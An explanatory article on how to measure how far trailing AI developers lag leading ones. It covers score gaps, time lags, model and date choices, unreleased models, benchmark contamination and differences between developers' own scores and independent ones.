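# How to measure the gap between leading and trailing AI developers

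## What it means to say that one AI developer is behind another

Governments, research groups and AI companies often publish conflicting estimates of how far one AI developer, or one country's developers, trails another. In spring 2026 the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), put the best US model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and described the gap between the two countries as "effectively closed". CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, whereas DeepSeek's own published test results implied a gap of about two months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated four months for a slightly different comparison, between models that anyone can download, the best of them mostly Chinese, and models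 that companies keep on their own servers.

Later data also give more than one figure. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

One AI developer can be behind another because its models score lower today, because they reached the same score later, or because it charges more for the same work. It can also be behind in one of these ways and ahead in another. Policy still depends on the size of the gap. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists among its main findings that downloadable models lag the best closed ones by less than a year, and that this changes the risks. If that estimate is right, an ability that only a few companies control today will be available to run on other people's computers within about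 a year.

### Benchmarks, models and the frontier

Almost every estimate starts by comparing models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be solving competition mathematics problems, fixing faults in real software or answering PhD-level science questions. Evaluators with results from many benchmarks often combine them into a capability index, which gives each model a single number. One example is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

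Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model themselves. A lag between open and closed models is not quite the same as a lag between China and the United States, because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open-weight. For example, Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight.

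The frontier is the highest capability that any model in a stated group has reached by a given date. Plotting the best score so far over time for one developer or group gives a line called the running best, which jumps when a new model beats every earlier one and stays flat otherwise. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro raised the ECI frontier to 150.3 in October 2025. GPT-5.1 came out five weeks later and scored 149.6, so the frontier did not change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 five days after that.

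Any statement about a gap needs a date, because the best result so far never falls and a follower can lose ground without getting any worse. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the list of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it ranked ninth, behind new models from four US companies.

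### Score gap, time lag and cost gap

Take two invented developers, A and B, and a benchmark with scores from 0 to 100.

| | Score, January 2025 | Score, July 2025 | Score, January 2026 | Price per task, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 50 | 60 | 80 | $20 |
| Developer B | no model yet | no model yet | 62 | $1 |

The score gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on the same date. In January 2026 it is 80 − 62, or 18 points.

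The time lag is how long before the follower the leader reached the same level. A stood at 60 in July 2025, just short of B's present 62, so B is about six months behind. (A straight line between A's July and January scores crosses 62 a couple of weeks after the July score, which would make the lag 5.4 months. That is more precision than three data points can bear.)

The cost gap is the difference in what the leader and the follower charge, or spend, for work of equal quality. B charges a twentieth of A's price for a task that both complete equally well, so B leads on cost. The cost gap can't be measured on tasks that only A can do, because B has no price to compare.

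A journalist could accurately write that B is 18 points behind, six months behind or twenty times cheaper. Real models can also be behind in capability but cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4, despite its lag in capability, cost less on five of seven benchmarks than the US model CAISI chose for comparison.

### How a score gap relates to a time lag

Write leader(t) for the leader's running best at date t and follower(t) for the follower's. The time lag L is the number that satisfies

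follower(t) = leader(t − L)

In words, the follower stands today where the leader stood a time L ago. Putting leader(t − L) in place of follower(t) in the score gap gives

leader(t) − follower(t) = leader(t) − leader(t − L) ≈ L × the leader's rate of progress

The middle expression is the leader's gain over the last period of length L. The approximation becomes exact if "rate" means the leader's average rate over that period. The choice of rate matters whenever the leader's rate is changing. Developer A gained 20 points in its last six months, about 3.3 a month, and at that rate 18 points takes 5.4 months, as before. Using A's average over the whole year, 2.5 points a month, would give 7.2 months for the same 18 points.

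Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, proposed the same relation for countries, regions and social groups. The paper distinguishes two ways to compare a pair of curves. A vertical comparison measures the difference in level at a given date, and a horizontal comparison measures the difference between the dates at which the curves reach a given level. In one of Sicherl's examples, men's average real wage in 1976 was 37% higher than women's. Men had already earned the women's 1976 wage in 1969, so women's wages lagged by seven years. The growth rate of men's wages connects the two figures. Those wages must have risen 37% over the seven years, or about 4.6% a year. At half that growth rate, the same 37% gap would have meant a lag of roughly fourteen years.

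When growth is very slow, a small gap can correspond to a long time lag. *S-Time-Distance* (2018) applied the method to life expectancy in the European Union and found that men were less than 7% below women but 26 years behind them.

Leading AI developers improve quickly, so a large gap in scores can amount to a short lag in time. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way advanced by 6 points a year. A follower seven points behind is therefore six months behind a leader improving by 14 points a year, but fourteen months behind one improving by 6. If the leader speeds up, the score gap widens even when the follower stays exactly six months behind.

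### What Stanford's 2.7% measures

Stanford's figure is a gap in scores from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the answers they prefer. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a 2026 study of Arena votes, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The process doesn't use an answer key, so a high rating means that people tend to prefer a model's answers, which is related to the answers being correct but not the same.

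In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the announcement by the group that started the site, explains, the difference between two ratings predicts how a vote between the two models will go. On the logistic curve it uses, with the 400-point scale customary in chess, the higher-rated model's chance of winning is

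1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So visitors should choose Claude in about 56 of every 100 votes that pick a winner. This edge is small, but OpenAI's best model also trailed Claude, by 22 points, and few people would have said the gap between those two companies had closed.

The percentage is much harder to interpret than the points because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil write in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the team multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they fall in the range of chess ratings, which they call "purely cosmetic". Without the added 1,000, the two models would score 503 and 464, and the US lead would be 8.4%, but the 39-point gap and the 56 votes in 100 it corresponds to would not change. Celsius temperatures also lack a natural zero, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.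 The same is true of the ECI, whose scale Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a difference in ECI points is informative but a percentage difference is not.

The 39-point gap can be converted into time. Stanford HAI reports that the top US rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points is roughly five months of progress, which falls between the two-month and eight-month figures that the 2.7% seemed to contradict. The conversion is crude because the voters and the set of models on the site both change over time, but it suggests that much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring the gap in different units. The ratings also fit poorly with the phrase "effectively closed", because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trailed the top US model by only 5 points in February 2025. The gap was therefore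 wider in March 2026 than thirteen months earlier.

### The same difficulty in economics

When economists compare things that differ in many ways, their answers also depend on the method. For example, China's economy is larger than that of the United States at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for what money buys in each country, but smaller at market exchange rates. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* uses purchasing-power parity and puts output in 2021 at $29 trillion for China and $24 trillion for the United States. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* gives Chinese output per head as $20,407 at purchasing-power parity and $12,613 at market rates. Reducing China's total output in the same proportion gives about $18 trillion, while the US figure, already in dollars, remains $24 trillion. Both calculations are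 sound, but purchasing-power parity suits comparisons of the volume of goods and services an economy produces, while market rates suit comparisons of what its money could buy abroad.

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of competition mathematics problems, 97% to 92%, but lost to it on a programming benchmark, 44% to 60%. Which model is ahead overall depends on how much weight each subject gets, and the scores alone can't determine that weight. Compilers of price indices face the same choice, with goods instead of tasks, when they pick the basket whose cost they will track. *The Ottawa Group after 30 Years* calls the baskets from the earlier and later periods "equally plausible" and says they will generally give different answers. The IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development* adds that one index is unlikely to serve every use equally well,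 and that the main use should decide how statisticians build it. Index-number theory, the first of two sets of economic tools that bear on AI comparisons, is the study of how to combine many separate changes or differences into one figure, and what each method assumes.

Hedonic measurement, the second toolkit, estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price, so that analysts can compare prices at equal quality even when products change between price checks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives the example of a $250 27-inch tube television that disappears from the shops and is replaced by a $1,250 42-inch plasma set. The sticker price rises by 400%, but the bureau estimates that a set with the plasma model's features would have cost about $1,345 in the earlier period, so at equal quality the price fell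 by 7.1%. Developer A's $20 and developer B's $1 need the same adjustment, because part of what A's customers pay for is work that B cannot yet do.

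## Choosing whom to compare, which models and which dates

Before calculating a lag, an evaluator has to decide who counts as the leader and the follower, then choose a model to represent each and an arrival date for each model. Each of these choices can change the result by months.

### Firms, countries, or open and closed models

Epoch AI has compared whole countries. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model then available and found when US models had reached the same level on the ECI. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Epoch AI left out the first model from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because its index data begin in January 2023 and neither was likely to have been at the true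 frontier.

The data behind that average end in December 2025. Epoch AI's next overall estimate, published in May 2026, is that open-weight models lag closed models by four months, or by six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching. Because this is a different gap, the estimate doesn't show that the Chinese lag fell from seven months to four. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on that comparison the lag had grown slightly.

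Over nearly the same period, the average gap was seven months for China and three for open models. One likely reason for the difference is that American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, count as open but not as Chinese. The two groups still overlap a good deal. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that many Chinese firms release their weights while most top American models remain closed.

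Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The measured lag can therefore differ by a few months depending on which US company it is measured from.

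Even a developer's country is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom in the data for its seven-month estimate, but under the United States alone in the May 2026 data. Under the earlier labels, Gemini 3 Pro would have put the United Kingdom on the frontier in November 2025.

### The best of many firms

A country's best model is the best of several attempts, which is usually better than a typical attempt. Take an invented follower country where each firm's current model is equally likely to score anything from 140 to 150 on an index. A single firm will average 145. The scores of n firms cut the ten-point range into n + 1 pieces, which are equally long on average, and the top score sits one piece below 150. So

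expected best of n firms = 140 + 10 × n/(n + 1)

The best of four firms averages 148 and the best of nine averages 149. Suppose the leading country has four firms, whose models score between 150 and 160 in the same way. The last column below converts points into months at 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the ECI frontier.

| Follower | Leader | Score gap | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
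| Typical firm (145) | Best of four firms (158) | 13 points | 11.1 months |
| Best of four firms (148) | Best of four firms (158) | 10 points | 8.6 months |
| Best of nine firms (149) | Best of four firms (158) | 9 points | 7.7 months |

The typical follower firm is equally good in every row. Pooling each country's firms cancels the effect only if each country has a similar number of firms and a similar spread among its firms.

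Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show the effect. As of 20 April, the best models from four Chinese developers scored 151.6 (Moonshot), 150.2 (Alibaba), 149.9 (Z.ai) and 146.5 (DeepSeek). The highest score is 2.1 points above the average of the four, equivalent to almost two months. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7, which put the group's best model 6.1 points behind (about five months) and DeepSeek's 11.3 points behind (nearly ten months).

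DeepSeek's figure was so large partly because of timing. A firm's time lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, so DeepSeek's grew by nearly five months between the release of V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Meanwhile, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and then Moonshot again overtook DeepSeek's score and one another's. When firms take turns like this, their pooled line stays closer to the leader over time than any one of them does. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares one firm with the whole US frontier, so it should also exceed a figure for China as a whole, unless DeepSeek had China's best model at the time.

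Part of a large group's advantage comes from measurement error. Every index score is imprecise, and the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Moonshot's score of 151.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of Alibaba's and Z.ai's best models.

The number of firms can also change over time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October and linked the narrowing to more Chinese developers matching DeepSeek's advances. More firms at DeepSeek's level would narrow the national gap even if the typical firm had not improved relative to its US rivals. This matters to a customer who can choose among all of them, but it isn't evidence that any particular Chinese company is catching up faster.

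A national frontier also obscures differences between a country's firms. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed US model that the article doesn't name.

### Which model represents a developer

Most developers sell several models at once, and the choice among them can change which developer appears to be ahead. In July 2026 Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted how often it beat each US rival. Kimi K3 won on 30 benchmarks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but on only 12 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so whether Moonshot appears to have overtaken Anthropic depends on which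 Claude model is used. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 won on 19.

Smaller versions of a flagship model, which developers usually sell for less, make the problem worse because they share its name. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156.1, GPT-5.4 mini 148.7 and GPT-5.4 nano 146.2. OpenAI released the full model and the mini twelve days apart, but the gap between their scores equals over six months of frontier progress. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, which is 2.9 points above the mini and 6.1 below GPT-5.4 Pro. Comparing flagships shows what each developer can do. Comparing a flagship with a smaller model is fair only if the comparison also accounts for price.

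Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they produce before answering. Epoch AI has tested GPT-5.2 at settings from no reasoning to "xhigh", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to 59,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). But it gives each model a single ECI score that covers all the settings. If a follower's model needs the highest setting to match a leader's model on a low one, the follower is further behind than equal scores suggest, at least for anyone who pays by the token. Readers can check for this if the evaluator reports the setting used for each model.

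The dates also depend on whether previews count. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025 and issued two more previews before the general version on 17 June. Epoch AI scored the March preview at 144.0, the May preview at 142.6 and the June versions at 146.2. Counting previews puts Google at 144 in March, twelve weeks earlier than counting only general releases. But excluding previews would remove some of the most important models, since the version of Gemini 3 Pro that took the top ECI score in November 2025 was a preview.

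### Which date counts

A model's release date can be the day its developer announces it, the day customers can use it or, if it is open-weight, the day anyone can download it. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, with access through its app and programming interface, and posted the weights on 4 November. Choosing one date over the other changes the measured lag by twelve days. EconoTimes doesn't specify which date it used to calculate its 93-day lag, so using the other date would give either 81 or 105 days.

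The delay was much longer for OpenAI's o3, at 117 days. Epoch AI lists its publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and its version date as 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released it. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 later passed o3 on the ECI, scoring 148.2 to o3's 147.3. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.5's version date as 27 January 2026 and its publication date as 2 February. Depending on which dates are used, the time between the two models is any of the following.

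| | Kimi K2.5 dated 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 dated 2 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 dated 20 December 2024 | 403 days | 409 days |
| o3 dated 16 April 2025 | 286 days | 292 days |

The gap ranges from 9.4 to 13.4 months depending on which dates are used, with the same models and scores throughout. Counting from release to release gives 286 days. Counting from the leader's announcement to the follower's release gives 403 days, which makes the follower look slower than a consistent rule would. A writer could also favor the follower by counting from the leader's release to the follower's announcement.

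Dates copied from a database also need checking. Epoch AI's publication date is sometimes that of a model's first version rather than the version Epoch tested. For example, an update to DeepSeek-V3 has a version date of 24 March 2025 but a publication date of 24 December 2024, so using the earlier date for the update's score would make DeepSeek look three months quicker than it was. Some dates are also wrong. One row of the Epoch AI data for the US–China estimate dates a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 to September 2024, although another row for the same version has the right year.

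A model can have more than one arrival date if its developer releases some capabilities later than others. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Astra thus has one arrival date for most work and a later one for the hardest cyber work. The later date should be used to measure a lag in cyber skills if the question is what the public can do.

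### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these dates mark when outsiders could see or use a model, but its developer had it earlier. The time between a model's completion and its public release is its hold-back time, which affects the measured lag.

Suppose the leader completes a model of a certain capability at date T₁ and releases it after a hold-back time h₁. The follower completes an equally capable model at date T₂ and releases it after h₂. The true lag is T₂ − T₁, but outsiders see only the releases:

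measured lag = (T₂ + h₂) − (T₁ + h₁) = (T₂ − T₁) + h₂ − h₁

In words, the measured lag equals the true lag plus the follower's hold-back time minus the leader's.

Suppose the leader completes its model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May, and the follower completes an equal one on 1 September and releases it on 1 October. The true lag is eight months, but the lag measured from release dates is five, because the leader held its model back for four months and the follower for only one. If the leader had waited until 1 August, the measured lag would have been two months, with no change in what either developer could build. Holding models back distorts the measured lag only when one developer does it for longer than the other.

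Outsiders rarely know a model's hold-back time, but an announcement can set a lower limit. If the o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 was essentially the model it released in April 2025, its hold-back time was at least 117 days. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the true gap, partly because leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

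By late 2026 there was direct evidence of stronger models inside the two best-known US developers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. The improvement over Mythos was smaller than the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. That same month OpenAI slowed the release of Astra after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

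The difference seems to have grown by November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. They also described a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public: an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic that it might "slow down or hold back". On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models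 to improve safety*, reported. (Its separate delay in training its next model is a different matter, because a later completion date shortens the true lag as well.)

None of this can yet be converted into a number of months. Outsiders can't test the internal models, and Anthropic says in its risk report, as quoted by Axios, that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Little is known about the other side of the formula either. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, and their releases may also be slowing. EconoTimes reported in late November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not launch until 2027 because of US limits on advanced computing. A chip shortage would increase the measured lag whether it delays training, which adds to the true lag, or leaves Z.ai with too few chips to serve a finished model to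 customers, which adds to the follower's hold-back time.

A halt to releases also affects the score gap sooner than the time lag. Suppose a single leader's last public model scores 160 and a follower's best model scores 150. Once the leader stops releasing, each improvement by the follower narrows the score gap. The time lag is not affected at first, because it depends on when the leader released models at the levels the follower is now reaching, and those releases have already happened. The halt distorts the time lag only when the follower passes 160, because the leader then has no public model at that level to compare with and the follower appears to be ahead. A pause by Anthropic alone has a smaller effect on the gap between countries, since other US companies can keep raising the public frontier.

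The formula treats the true lag as independent of hold-back times, which may be wrong. A follower can make some of its progress through distillation, which means training its own models on the outputs of stronger ones, in this case those the leader has released. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count distillation among the American contributions to Chinese capabilities and think its influence is plausibly significant. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious but argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and points to original work in Chinese research papers. To the extent that followers do depend on distillation, a leader that withholds a model lengthens the true lag, because followers can't train on its outputs, while making the measured lag look shorter.

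## Choosing tests and running them fairly

A test score can misstate what a model can do. The developer may have trained the model on the test's questions or close copies of them, or published only the tests and settings that suit its model. The test may be too easy to separate good models, or the evaluator may have run two models under unequal conditions. These faults distort the measured lag only when they affect the leader and the follower differently, because if both scores are five points too high, the gap between them is still right.

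### Leaked, imitated and worn-out tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many models may have trained on benchmark questions, a problem known as data contamination, and that most developers neither track nor disclose it. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

A developer can also raise a score without any leaked test questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can build practice tasks that closely mimic those in a public benchmark and train on them. The model gets better at tasks of that kind, but its score then overstates its ability at the wider range of work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Deleting the exact test questions from the training data wouldn't fix this.

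Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. The scores below, in percent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai with closed US models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition math) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
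| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on the first two tests and 12 to 19 points behind on the other three. The math test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and GLM-5.2's lead of 1.5 points is less than half a problem.

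When a test saturates, the score gap shrinks toward zero, but the measured time lag stops changing. If the leader reached 98% in January and the follower reached it in July, the lag on that test will stay at six months whatever either developer does next, because neither can score much higher.

Models can look tied in one subject and not in another. Using data through March 2026, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models scored within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, while their scores on GPQA Diamond spanned 9.1 points.

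Cloutier and colleagues deal with saturation by changing the tests from one period to the next. For models from 2022 to 2024, they used word problems and short programming exercises, then competition math for the first reasoning models. Since late 2025 they have used long tasks for agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. New tests separate current models better and give developers less time to train for them. But no single benchmark then covers the whole period, so the evaluator can't track scores on one test from start to finish.

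### Public and private tests

A private benchmark is harder to train for because the evaluator keeps its tasks from developers. In a 2026 analysis, the people who run WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning coding, found that the best open-weight models were 8–10 months behind the best closed models on eight private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on nine public ones. Each of the roughly 110 data points is the time between the first closed model and the first open one to reach a given score. On both sets, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

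The authors suspect that developers of open models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train more deliberately for public tests. That is plausible, but the private and public benchmarks differ in other ways. Reasoning tests showed a longer lag than other subjects, and all three were private, so some of the difference may come from the subject. Some may also come from who reported the scores. Four of the nine public benchmarks (GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench) rely largely on scores that developers or other outsiders submitted, whereas none of the private ones do.

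The authors also list faults in the data, most of which would make the lag look too long.

| Fault | Likely effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private set of very hard math problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through companies' services. Closed models may therefore have had an advantage on both. | Too long on private tests |
| Outside hosting companies sometimes run open models with subtle faults that lower their scores. | Too long, mainly on private tests |
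| Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model has more chances to cross a score early by luck. | Too long |
| Many scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers themselves. | Unclear |
| Developers train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, including private ones, and open-model developers may do so more. | Too short as a guide to real work |

The hosting problem affects private tests most. Sending secret tasks to a Chinese developer's own service risks exposing them, so WeirdML, Epoch AI and METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, use outside hosts that promise not to store the data. Some of the difference between private and public results could therefore come from flaws in the private testing rather than from training on public tests. The authors can't say how many months these flaws add to the measured gap.

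CAISI avoids the hosting problem by downloading open-weight models and running them on servers it controls. No evaluator can do this with a closed model. The tasks have to go through a service that the developer or its cloud partner runs, so each test of a closed model makes a private benchmark a little less private.

Splitting one benchmark into a public part and a secret part gives a cleaner check for leaks, because both parts have the same subject and scoring. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) did this with a new test of teamwork in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, releasing 160 tasks and holding back 80. Each model scored about the same on both parts, as expected for a benchmark too new for anyone to have trained on. If a later model does much better on the public part, that will be evidence that its developer trained on those tasks.

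Seven open-weight models still averaged 31.2 points below the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a wide gap can appear without any leak. The gap between the best models in each group was narrower, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 59.9 and Gemini 4 Argon 76.6 at their default settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that distillation partly explains the gap, because it passes on style more readily than ability. If so, open-weight models would do worst on unfamiliar kinds of task, and private benchmarks may show a longer lag partly because their tasks are unusual.

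### Developers' claims and independent results

DeepSeek's two-month figure comes from results that put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's eight-month figure comes from results that put it level with GPT-5. The figures differ because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. When CAISI repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test, it reproduced the result. But CAISI also used tests that weren't in DeepSeek's report, including ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking exercises. V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 to Opus 4.6's 63%, and 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond to Opus 4.6's 46%.

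This doesn't mean that DeepSeek hid bad results. PortBench, another test on which V4 Pro did poorly, is a private benchmark that CAISI built, so DeepSeek could not have reported a score on it. CAISI committed to its full set of tests in advance, so it could not choose tests by their results. The commitment protects less well against bias in the choice of subjects, because an evaluator who hasn't seen any scores can still favor one side by testing what that side's developers work on hardest.

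Z.ai made a narrower claim for GLM-5.2, which it released on 16 June 2026. It placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber capabilities to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

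Z.ai's claim was only about coding, so the overall result doesn't contradict it, but the PortBench result does. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro (44%) and below both Opus 4.8 (61%) and Opus 4.6 (60% in CAISI's earlier tests). The 19-point difference from Opus 4.8 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But PortBench only tests translating programs, and a model could be weak at that and still be strong at writing them.

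Z.ai's own results also show how a narrow choice of tests can make a trailing developer seem to have nearly caught up. Digital Applied (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 81.0 to Opus 4.8's 85.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and within a point of it on FrontierSWE. On SWE-Marathon, which consists of extremely long tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 13.0 to Opus 4.8's 26.0.

Which benchmarks a developer chooses to publish can matter as much as the scores. scaling01 sorted the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 and found that 24 tested vision or agent work. None tested cyber skills or long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 accepts that Kimi K3 codes about as well as the leading US models, but not that Moonshot's list shows it is better overall.

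Developers may also overstate their scores on the tests they do report. In *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, Sam Donahue collected 194 pairs of scores, each with a developer's result and an independent evaluator's result for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6).

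US and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they overstated their scores. The p-value for the difference is 0.29 on the project's results page and 0.13 in Donahue's summary. Both are too high to rule out chance, but neither shows that the two groups overstate their scores equally.

According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the comparison is also limited to the 15 benchmarks that had enough data, and it can't detect training on test questions, which would raise both scores in a pair. Comparing scores on the same test also doesn't show whether a developer chose that test because its model did well on it, which is the main issue with DeepSeek's two-month figure.

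If every developer overstates its own scores by five points, this distorts the measured gap only when an evaluator compares a self-reported score with an independent one. For example, the hypothetical developer A gained about 3.3 points a month. If an evaluator took A's score from an independent test and B's from B's own announcement, B would look five points better than it is, and so about a month and a half closer to A.

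Overstatement probably varies by benchmark. Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for the best model it had tested from each of several companies. The seven scores that came from developers were on average only 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.2 points lower and Qwen 3's was 0.4 points higher. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so developers have fewer settings to adjust than on a test where an agent works on software for hours.

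### Test conditions

An evaluator can test every model under identical conditions or tailor the conditions to each model. Identical conditions are easier to defend, but they can penalize a model that needs a particular prompt. Tailoring gives a better measure of what each model can do, but only if the evaluator puts equal effort into it for every model. CAISI combines the two approaches by running all models with the same agent software and token budgets, while using the developers' recommended settings for open-weight models.

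The prompt alone can make a large difference to scores. For the math tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were at most about two points apart on each of CAISI's three math tests, so leaving out the prompt could have changed which model came first.

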